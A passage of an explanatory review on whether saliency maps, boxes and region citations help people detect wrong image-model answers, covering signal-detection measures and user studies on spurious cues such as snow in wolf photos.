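# Whether visual evidence highlights help people detect wrong model answers

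## What a highlight shows and how error detection is measured

Image models take a picture and return an answer about it, such as the species of a bird, the likely diagnosis for a mole or the total on a scanned invoice. Many also return a highlight, which is a mark on the picture, such as a heatmap, outline or box, that the model's designers offer as evidence for the answer. The hope is that a person who sees which part of the picture an answer rests on can notice when that part doesn't support the answer, and overrule the model.

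Researchers have run many experiments on whether people actually do this. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 of them on heatmaps and closely related methods alone. To interpret these experiments, one has to know what information a given highlight carries and what the experimenters counted as success.

### How highlights are made

A saliency map is a heatmap that software computes from a model to show which pixels or areas most affected its output. Many methods exist, but more than half of the studies in Müller's review used Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on convolutional neural networks, image models that pass a picture through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that run high where its pattern turns up in the picture. Detectors in the last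 of these layers respond to fairly abstract things, parts of objects for instance, and the grid still preserves their position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start by giving every feature map in that layer a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's score for class $c$, say "tiger cat", before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The derivative is the amount by which the score would change if that one value rose slightly. Summing over the grid and dividing by $Z$, the number of cells, averages these amounts, so each feature map ends up with one number: positive if more of its pattern would raise the score for "tiger cat", negative if more of it would lower the score. The heatmap is then

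$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The sum adds the feature maps position by position, each multiplied by its weight. ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero, so only areas that count in favour of the class remain highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because the negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture.

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and its smooth contours appear only when software stretches it to the size of the picture. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class. The same network can produce a cat map and a dog map from one photograph of both animals, and it can produce a map for its own answer even when that answer is wrong. The sum over $k$ also removes the information about which pattern contributed, so stripes and pointed ears appear in the same red. Selvaraju and colleagues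 concede that the map can find the cat while leaving it unclear why the network calls it a tiger cat.

Other methods share this last limit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a method that passes the network's output back, layer by layer, to the pixels. On a photograph that the network correctly labelled "train", the map marked the rails. On another that the network mislabelled "train", it marked something that looks like a rail. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their tracks, but viewers have to infer this because the map marks only locations in the image.

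Boxes come from more varied sources, including object detectors, models that find things of a given type and draw a rectangle around them. In a colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2022), which *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses, doctors watched video clips in which an AI system put a green box around a lesion. They had to decide whether the lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The box showed them which lesion to judge but not what kind it was.

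A box can also be made from a heatmap. To test how well Grad-CAM locates objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the areas where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its peak value and drew a rectangle around the largest connected patch. The rectangle has crisp edges, but the grid underlying the heatmap is still coarse.

Human annotators also draw boxes, usually so that researchers can score a model against them, but different annotators' boxes can differ considerably. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, a benchmark of questions about documents, cite an earlier benchmark in which annotators' boxes had an average overlap of 0.50. Overlap here is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so at 0.50, two boxes of equal size each cover two thirds of the other.

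Region citations are the newest kind of highlight. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and a region citation is a box or area that it gives as evidence for its answer. The model writes the citation as text, usually four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a format in which these numbers run from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the picture. On a photograph 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, [100, 250, 400, 500] therefore means a box from pixel 200 to pixel 800 across and from 250 to 500 down.

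The Qwen Team trained the model to produce such numbers using public collections of pictures with labelled boxes. It also used pictures in which an earlier Qwen model proposed objects, that model and a detector located them, and a filter removed doubtful cases. Data like these teach a model where named objects are, but they don't record which pixels a model used for a particular answer. A saliency map is at least calculated from the network's own score, whereas a region citation is another output and can be wrong even when the answer is right.

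Even the size of a highlight may have little to do with the evidence. The prompts in *DocAttriBench* (2026), another document benchmark, instruct the model to box an entire paragraph, table or figure if the evidence is part of one. *VISTAQA* (2026) also distinguishes marking where the answer object is from marking what makes the answer correct. If someone asks whether the dog in a picture is a wolfhound, a box around the dog marks only where it is, which gives a viewer who already knew that nothing new to check.

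Ma and colleagues use a stricter definition of evidence in their answer key. They blank out one element of a document at a time and count it as crucial if a strong model then fails to answer. Nobody applies this test to a region citation before a user sees it.

### Judging the model and judging the image

Müller's review sorts 68 studies of highlights by what they asked people to do. A little over half used AI-focused tasks, in which people judge the model. About 40% used image-focused tasks, in which people decide about the image itself, with the model's answer as advice. The rest used both.

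The study by Alqaraawi and colleagues is AI-focused, since its 64 participants had to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture, not identify the animal themselves. Each picture came with twelve similar ones and the network's results on those: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps on the twelve examples. They predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without maps.

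A melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues (2024), another of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalyse, used an image-focused task. The 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions from images, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis plus written reasons and marked regions. They could use the model or ignore it.

Applying a result from one kind of task to the other would be risky. Someone auditing a model wants to know how it behaves, so an AI-focused task is close to their real work. But a doctor needs a diagnosis, and a highlight that helps people predict the model's output may not help with that. Müller notes that results from the two kinds of task can differ, and that some researchers therefore caution against using AI-focused tasks as a substitute for decisions.

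### The measures

Suppose people see a set of model answers and accept or reject each one. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that they accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which gives:

- over-reliance rate = $F$
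- detection rate = $1 - F$, the share of wrong answers that people reject
- under-reliance rate = $1 - H$

Someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate needs a companion that takes account of $H$. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, provides one. It assumes that each answer leaves the viewer with some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. At zero the viewer cannot tell right from wrong at all. The response criterion, $c$, is the point on the scale above which the viewer says yes. Berger and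 colleagues give the formulas in this form:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A negative $c$ means a person generally tends to accept answers, and a positive $c$ means they generally tend to reject them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues, for different reasons, for a similar separation between how often people follow a model and how well they tell cases apart.

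If a participant accepts none of the wrong answers, $z(F)$ is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong answers accepted and 1 to the number seen. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same correction when measuring whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction is fine with many trials but rather arbitrary with few. A participant who accepts no wrong answers gets a $z(F)$ of −1.28 after seeing four and −1.98 after seeing twenty.

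The other problem is that "accept" in an image-focused task usually just means that the person's final answer matches the model's. Suppose someone ignores the model entirely and is right 80% of the time on a two-way choice. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will match about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. This gives them a fairly good $d'$ of 1.68, even though they never evaluated any advice.

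Berger and colleagues avoid this by counting only the cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Across ten datasets, some of medical images and others of text, people switched to the model's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled shares give a $d'$ of roughly 0.4. A $d'$ over all cases is a different quantity from a $d'$ over disagreements, so a reader comparing two experiments has to check which one each used.

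### A worked example

In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One group of people judges the answers without highlights, and a similar group judges them with highlights.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 82 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% |
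| Under-reliance rate | 12.5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Response criterion, $c$ | −0.58 | −1.08 |

Correct decisions are right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected: 70 + 10 without highlights and 76 + 6 with them. Accuracy rises by two points, which would look like a modest success if a paper reported nothing else. But the group with highlights catches only 6 of the 20 errors, while the other group catches 10. Sensitivity hardly changes, but the criterion shifts. People with highlights accept both right and wrong answers more readily, and this raises accuracy because most of the answers are right.

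It stops paying when the model gets worse. If $p$ is the share of model answers that are right, accuracy is

$$p\,H + (1-p)(1-F)$$

If half the answers were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 69% without highlights (0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 62.5% with them (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3). Highlights would then lower accuracy by about six points. They would make no difference to accuracy if the model were right about 73% of the time. People might grow warier if half the answers were wrong, so this is not a forecast, but it does show that an accuracy figure depends on the mix of right and wrong answers that the experimenters chose. Readers can redo the calculation for a different mix only if the experimenters report results for right and wrong answers separately. Many do not. Raees and Papangelis chose 22 studies because they measured appropriate reliance in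 some objective way, but only 13 of them reported over-reliance and 8 under-reliance, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions.

Overall agreement doesn't measure how well people detect errors either. The group without highlights accepted 80 of 100 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, which looks like perfect calibration, but they accepted half of the wrong answers.

Questionnaires about trust don't measure error detection either. Researchers often ask participants how far they trust the model, and 20 of the 22 studies collected subjective ratings of some kind. But trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people catch errors in individual answers. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. In the invented example, the group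 that accepted 90 answers would quite likely report more trust than the group that accepted 80, even though it missed more errors. In real data, Müller found that saliency maps often raised self-reported trust without improving the joint performance of people and models.

All of these comparisons need a group that sees the model's answers without the highlight. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with a no-explanation condition. Studies that only compare maps with each other can rank them, but cannot show whether any map is better than none. Alqaraawi and colleagues criticize two early, influential experiments on text classifiers for lacking a no-explanation group. Participants did well with explanations, but might have done as well without them.

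To measure the effect of a highlight, the baseline also has to differ from the test condition only in the highlight. The colonoscopy doctors saw the green box in both sessions and the model's diagnosis only in the later one, so the comparison measures the effect of the diagnosis, not the box. The melanoma study included a phase with the diagnosis alone, but its last phase added the regions and written reasons together, when the clinicians were seeing the same lesions for the third time. Any change in that phase could come from the regions, the text or another look at the lesions.

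## When a highlight lets people see that a model is wrong

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and its heatmap is brightest over the patient's shoulder. A viewer who knows that pneumonia is a lung disease can see that the highlight is in the wrong place and trust the answer less. Designers hope highlights will expose errors in this way. This requires that the viewer knows where the evidence should be, that the highlight reflects what the model based its answer on, and that the error shows up as a misplaced highlight. If the heatmap had been brightest over the lungs, the answer could still have been wrong, but the highlight would have given the viewer no reason to doubt it.

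The highlight is useful here because the viewer doesn't need to know how to read the X-ray. With everyday photographs it would be redundant, since anyone who sees a barn labeled "flagpole" already knows the label is wrong. Researchers who test lay people on everyday photographs therefore tend to hide the model's answer and ask people to guess it, or to guess whether it will be right. In these AI-focused tasks, a guess is correct if it matches what the model did.

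### What people assume before they see a map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) built a mathematical theory in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* around the guess people make about a model's answer before they see a saliency map. Psychological research has found that when people know little about somebody's preferences or beliefs, they tend to assume that these resemble their own. Yang and colleagues propose that people likewise expect an image classifier to give the answer they would give themselves, until a saliency map suggests otherwise. They call this belief projection.

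Write $x$ for the picture, $m$ for the saliency map and $c$ for a possible answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a person assigns to answer $c$ after seeing the map:

$$P(c \mid m, x) = \frac{p(m \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(m \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the person's guess before the map, so this is where projection comes in. The other term, $p(m \mid c, x)$, measures how well the map fits answer $c$. The theory assumes that people judge the fit by comparing the map with the area they would have marked themselves to justify $c$:

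$$p(m \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\right]$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity between the two maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the fit drops as similarity falls. If only two answers are possible, dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other leaves

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid m, x)}{P(c_2 \mid m, x)} = \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left[\lambda(s_1 - s_2)\right]$$

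*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, includes a picture of a barn that a classifier labelled "flagpole". The map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. In an example with invented numbers, a viewer starts out 75% sure that the classifier answered "barn", so the odds on "flagpole" are 1 to 3. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to what the viewer would mark for a flagpole and 0.3 to what they would mark for a barn, and $\lambda$ is 4. Seeing the map multiplies the odds by $\exp(4 \times (0.8 - 0.3)) = \exp(2)$, about 7.4, so the viewer ends up about 71% sure that the classifier answered "flagpole".

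Only the difference between the two similarities matters. If people would mark the same area to justify either answer, the difference is zero and the map doesn't change their guess. So a map over the animal's face should not help someone guess whether a classifier answered "red fox" or "kit fox".

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues took 89 photographs and a standard convolutional network that labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, people chose which of two labels the network had given. One was the true label, and the other was the network's answer if it was wrong, or a class it often confuses with the true one if it was right. 41 people did this without maps and 46 others did it with them. Two further groups, totalling 137 people, drew the areas they thought mattered for each label, and Yang and colleagues used these drawings to calculate the similarities.

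Without maps, people expected the network to be right in 73% of trials, although it was right on only a third of the pictures. When the network was wrong, people predicted its answer 33% of the time without maps and 47% with them, which matches the regression coefficient of 0.14 that Yang and colleagues report for maps on wrong answers. For right answers, the regression adds an interaction of −0.17, which makes the effect of maps −0.03. People predicted 86% of right answers without maps and 83% with them. The theory reproduced this pattern even though the formula does not include whether the network was right, and it predicted people's responses better than a version without the map.

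Results varied a good deal around the average. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people predicted the network less accurately with the map than without it. Even with maps, they expected a correct answer on more than half of the pictures the network got wrong.

### Better discrimination or general suspicion

The gain on wrong answers may come from people predicting errors more often for right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because the maps look odd, rather than from an improved ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

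The 2021 experiment provides a check. Its 631 participants did the same task, with two network errors for every right answer. Some saw only the picture and two labels. Others also saw saliency maps, example images of each class, or both. The table compares the 2022 groups with two of the 2021 groups: 76 people who saw no explanation, and 66 who saw maps plus examples selected to be helpful. "Accepting" an answer means predicting that the network gave the true label, and $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the published averages.

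| | 2022, no maps | 2022, maps | 2021, no explanation | 2021, maps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers predicted | 86% | 83% | 85% | 79% |
| Wrong answers predicted | 33% | 47% | 33% | 44% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Response criterion, $c$ | −0.76 | −0.51 | −0.75 | −0.48 |

In both experiments, the criterion moved towards zero by about a quarter, so people with maps were more likely to predict an error whether or not the network had made one. Sensitivity also rose in the 2022 experiment but hardly changed in the 2021 one.

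The 2021 gain comes from examples and maps together, but Yang and colleagues also estimated the effect of maps alone across all 631 people. Maps multiplied the odds that someone would expect a correct answer by about 0.65 when the network was wrong and by about 0.57 when it was right. This looks much like general suspicion, since maps made people doubt right answers at least as much as wrong ones.

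Doubting the model helps when two thirds of its answers are wrong, as they were in both experiments. If the network were right 80% of the time and people behaved as they did here, the 2021 explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 75% to 72%, and the 2022 maps would leave it at about 75%. A classifier good enough to deploy would probably be right more than 80% of the time.

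One result suggests that maps do more than make people suspicious of the network. Seven raters scored how well they knew each pair of classes, and without maps, the more familiar the pair, the worse people were at predicting the network's errors. That fits belief projection, in which people expect a network to find easy what they find easy. Maps weakened the effect of familiarity, somewhat more on wrong answers than on right ones. So when people know the classes well, maps may help them tell a network's errors from its successes, though the improvement looks small.

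### Learning to anticipate a model

The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps raised the share of correct predictions by only about six percentage points, tested a harder skill. The maps appeared only on the example pictures, so participants couldn't compare a marked area on the new picture with the place where they expected the evidence. They had to work out from the examples what the network responds to and apply this to the new picture.

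Their errors again look like projection. They predicted that the network would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Random guessing would have given 50%.

The maps changed what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to list the features that the network was sensitive to, then sorted the answers into things a map can mark, such as ears or legs, and general properties, such as colour or image quality. Markable features made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. This focus may have a drawback, because contrast and lighting can also cause errors but have no location for a map to mark. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps draw attention away from such properties. Misses are also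 a problem, because when the network fails to detect a horse, there is little evidence for "horse" to highlight and the map is nearly empty.

Two other experiments used visual question answering models, which take a picture and a question and return a short answer. These models were forerunners of today's vision-language models. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 online workers for *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 pictures, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

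Workers got much better at predicting what the model would do when they were told after each training picture what it had done. Their accuracy at predicting success or failure was about 13 points higher than the 62.7% of workers without feedback, and their accuracy at predicting the exact answer went from 21% to 51%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM maps and attention maps, which show how heavily the model weights each part of the picture as it computes an answer. They found no significant difference when workers saw the maps throughout, only in training, or, for workers who had no feedback, only in the test.

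Part of the reason may be the kind of error this model made. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Feedback on 50 pictures makes such a habit obvious, but a map of one picture doesn't reveal it. The maps did contain some information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% when given the question and general image features. But the network had trained on far more cases than any worker saw. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

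*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result. Ninety people in six groups of 15 predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. One group saw no explanations. The others saw an attention map, outlined objects, boxes with text, an attention map they could redraw, or all of these. Everyone learned the model's answer after each trial. Explanations improved predictions when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001), but the improvement when it was right was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

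These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because they come from a chi-squared test that treats every trial as independent, yet each person contributed dozens or hundreds of trials. The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported a single accuracy for right and wrong answers together, so a gain on wrong answers could have been cancelled out by a loss on right ones. That is roughly what happened in Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment, after accounting for the proportions of right and wrong answers.

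In Müller's review, when saliency maps helped in AI-focused tasks, they usually helped only with incorrect predictions. Belief projection offers an explanation. People already expect the model to be right, so they predict its successes well without help, and nearly all the room for improvement is in predicting its errors.

Attention maps may be better suited to showing which kinds of question a model handles well than to exposing individual wrong answers. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four question types (actions, attributes, objects and counts) by how well a model handled them. Everybody saw the model's top answers and its confidence in them, and half also saw attention maps. For one model, the correlation between people's final rankings and the true order was 0.92 with maps and 0.61 without. For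 the other, it was 0.81 with maps and 0.76 without, which wasn't a significant difference. The evidence is thin, with only ten people in each group.

### Errors in the wrong place and errors in the right place

A highlight lands somewhere surprising only when the model makes a wrong-place error, which means it based its answer on a part of the picture that is irrelevant to what the picture shows. Labelling a barn "flagpole" because of its weathervane is an example. Labelling a red fox "kit fox" because of its ears is a right-place error, since the ears are a sensible thing to go by but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

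Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the same experiment on three pairs of classes that differ in this respect. They recruited 1,150 people and, after exclusions, tested about 240 on each pair. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the network's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without maps. Six groups each saw maps from a different method, including Grad-CAM, and one group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, computed without using the network.

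The first pair of classes was huskies and wolves, which the network had learned to tell apart by the background, a spurious cue. Half of the network's answers in the study were wrong, and the errors came from relying on the wrong part of the image. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted the network's answers 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people without maps. A control group that also had something extra to look at scored 61.4%, so the extra material alone did not explain the gain.

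The second pair was two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. People didn't know where the evidence should be, so they had no expectations a map could contradict. Maps still helped by teaching them where to look. In the first round, people with the best method correctly predicted 83.2% of the network's answers, compared with 70.1% for people without maps, and the gap narrowed as the group without maps caught up. The benefit came from learning the network's strategy rather than from noticing a mismatch between the map and the expected evidence.

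For the third pair, Colin and colleagues chose red foxes and kit foxes because a good general-purpose network often confuses them, and again they made half the answers wrong. None of the six methods beat the baseline. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps scored 54.1% and people without maps 58.8%, a difference within the noise. Colin and colleagues attribute the result to a shared limit of saliency maps, which mark where the decisive area is but not what about it was decisive.

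To check this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes were, using a score that approximates human judgements. The maps were less useful when the areas were more alike, and the foxes had high similarity scores for every method. The relation is strong, but it is based on three pairs of classes that also differ in other ways. It agrees with what the formula of Yang and colleagues implies for two answers that people would justify with the same area.

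More accurate maps may not solve the problem. Developers often grade saliency methods by faithfulness, for instance by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the network's score falls. Colin and colleagues found that these grades were at best weakly related to how much a method helped people, and possibly negatively related.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many errors are of each kind. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) roughly counted the errors of each kind for one strong classifier and tested what maps convey about them. They randomly sampled pictures that the classifier had mislabelled and sorted them by probable cause. Then they told online workers the correct label and that the classifier had got it wrong, and asked them to pick the classifier's answer from five options, four of them random.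 In the second and better controlled of their two experiments, separate groups of workers judged the same 200 pictures with and without maps.

| Probable cause of the error | Pictures | Correct guesses, no maps | Correct guesses, maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer based on part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Answer refers to another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Confusion with a similar-looking class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
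| Answer suggested by the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All pictures | 200 | 73% | 63% |

More than half of the pictures involve confusions between similar-looking classes, the closest match to right-place errors. People guessed much worse on these with maps. Without a map, a worker can choose the option that looks most like the object, which is usually correct when the other four options are random, and the maps seem to have distracted people from that strategy. For errors based on part of the object or on another object, maps produced small gains, neither significant.

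The background errors don't fit this pattern. They are clear wrong-place errors, yet maps made people's guesses significantly worse in both experiments. One explanation is that the task doesn't measure error detection, because the workers already knew the answer was wrong and had to guess what it was. In one example, the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although it contained no curtain. A map that marks the surroundings could make someone doubt that label, but noticing that the picture shows a bathroom is more help in guessing it. Shen and Huang also put five maps from three methods on the page at once, which may have confused people. This group had only 18 pictures, so the result is more a reason for caution than a refutation of the pattern.

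Shen and Huang made the count themselves by looking at the pictures, for a classifier that was right about 79% of the time. As models improve, the crude errors, where the highlight falls in the wrong place, may well be among the first to disappear. That would leave a larger share of errors that no highlight can expose.

Highlights may even do harm when they mark the right place but the model's answer is wrong. In the larger of the two visual question answering studies by Alipour and colleagues, people rated how helpful each explanation was before they predicted whether the model would be right. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong.

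## Whether highlights expose reliance on spurious cues

Highlights have the best chance of exposing a wrong answer when the error comes from a spurious cue. This is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If the cue lies outside the object, the highlight should fall outside it too. Colin and colleagues found that highlight maps helped most when the network relied on such a cue.

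Checking a model's answers one by one won't reveal that it relies on a spurious cue, because the cue usually indicates the right class and most of the answers are correct. The errors appear later, on pictures where the cue and the class no longer occur together. A developer therefore has to judge the model as a whole, and a highlight on a correct answer can be as informative as one on a wrong answer.

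### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a highlighting method called LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results and highlights the patches that contributed most to the answer.

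Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, with snow in every wolf picture and in none of the husky pictures. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers, two of which were wrong. The errors were on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with highlights and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

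Before seeing the highlights, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

This is good evidence that a highlight can help people work out what a model relies on, but the conditions were very favourable. The classifier relied almost entirely on one visible cue, and two of the ten pictures showed it making mistakes because of that cue. The students knew what spurious correlations were, and nearly half of them had already thought of snow. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. Nobody judged a sound classifier, so the fall in trust could partly reflect general suspicion.

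### Judging how much a cue matters

Real models often use the object and the cue together, so the viewer has to judge which one matters more. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether saliency maps help viewers make this judgment. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks on versions of this collection that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what a network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers.

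Kim and colleagues then showed each of 50 online workers maps from one of two networks, either the one whose captions had always been correct or the one whose captions had always been random. For each class and each of two map methods, workers saw four pictures with maps and rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

The workers identified the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs, they rated the caption as more important in the network trained with correct captions, although that network relied mainly on the picture. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one map method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on which method they used.

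The result probably differs from the wolf experiment because these maps marked parts of both the object and the caption. Viewers had to compare marks scattered over a large object with marks on a thin strip of text, and a map gives no total for either. Tong and Kagal (2020) found a similar weakness when they varied how biased an image classifier was and looked at how its explanations changed. The explanations gave a poor estimate of the degree of bias, and Tong and Kagal warn that using them could introduce further bias into the analysis.

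Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method called TCAV. The user supplies example pictures of a property, such as stripes, and TCAV calculates how sensitive the network's score for a class is to that property. Its scores closely matched the results of the captionless test. However, Kim and colleagues didn't ask workers to interpret the scores, so the experiment shows that people did poorly with the maps but not that they would have done better with TCAV.

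### Noticing a fault without rejecting the model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would reject a faulty model. The 54 participants, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and saliency maps from one of three methods. They rated whether the company should sell the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

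Adebayo and colleagues made four faulty cases from one network design that distinguishes ten dog breeds. In the spurious-cue case, they gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so a network that had learned the backgrounds could still name the breeds correctly.

| Model | How Adebayo and colleagues made it | Median rating: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients maps |
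|---|---|---|
| Sound | Normal training | 4, 4, 3 |
| Spurious cue | Each breed on its own background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Random labels | Shuffled the breed names in the training data | 1 or 2 for every method |
| Damaged network | Reset the last layer to random values | Participants rejected it |
| Unfamiliar breeds | Sound network, shown breeds it had not learned | Participants rejected it |

In the last three cases, participants relied mainly on the answers, which were visibly wrong, and rarely gave the maps as their reason. Only the spurious cue left the answers looking plausible, so it was the best test of the maps. With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for the faulty model was two points lower than for the sound one. With Integrated Gradients maps, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher on average than the sound one (3.05 against 2.81).

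Most participants who judged the model with the spurious cue said the maps had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Yet their ratings ranged widely, and some still recommended selling it. This may be reasonable, because a tester who sees a correct answer and an odd heatmap has to decide whether the model or the heatmap is at fault, and the maps for the sound model also looked wrong to many people. Only 30% of participants with Gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps cited highlights in the expected location as a reason for their rating of the sound model.

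### Known and unknown cues

In all these experiments, the cue was in the pictures that people saw. A developer who receives a finished model doesn't know which cue to look for, or whether there is one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In each faulty model's training data, the cue appeared with only one class. For example, the tag was on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

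To confirm that a model had learned its cue, they took pictures without the cue that the model had assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. If $x$ is the original picture, $x^{+}$ the same picture with the cue, $f$ the model's answer and $j$ the cue's class, the score is

$$SC = P\left(f(x^{+}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right)$$

They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85 for one of the cues and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

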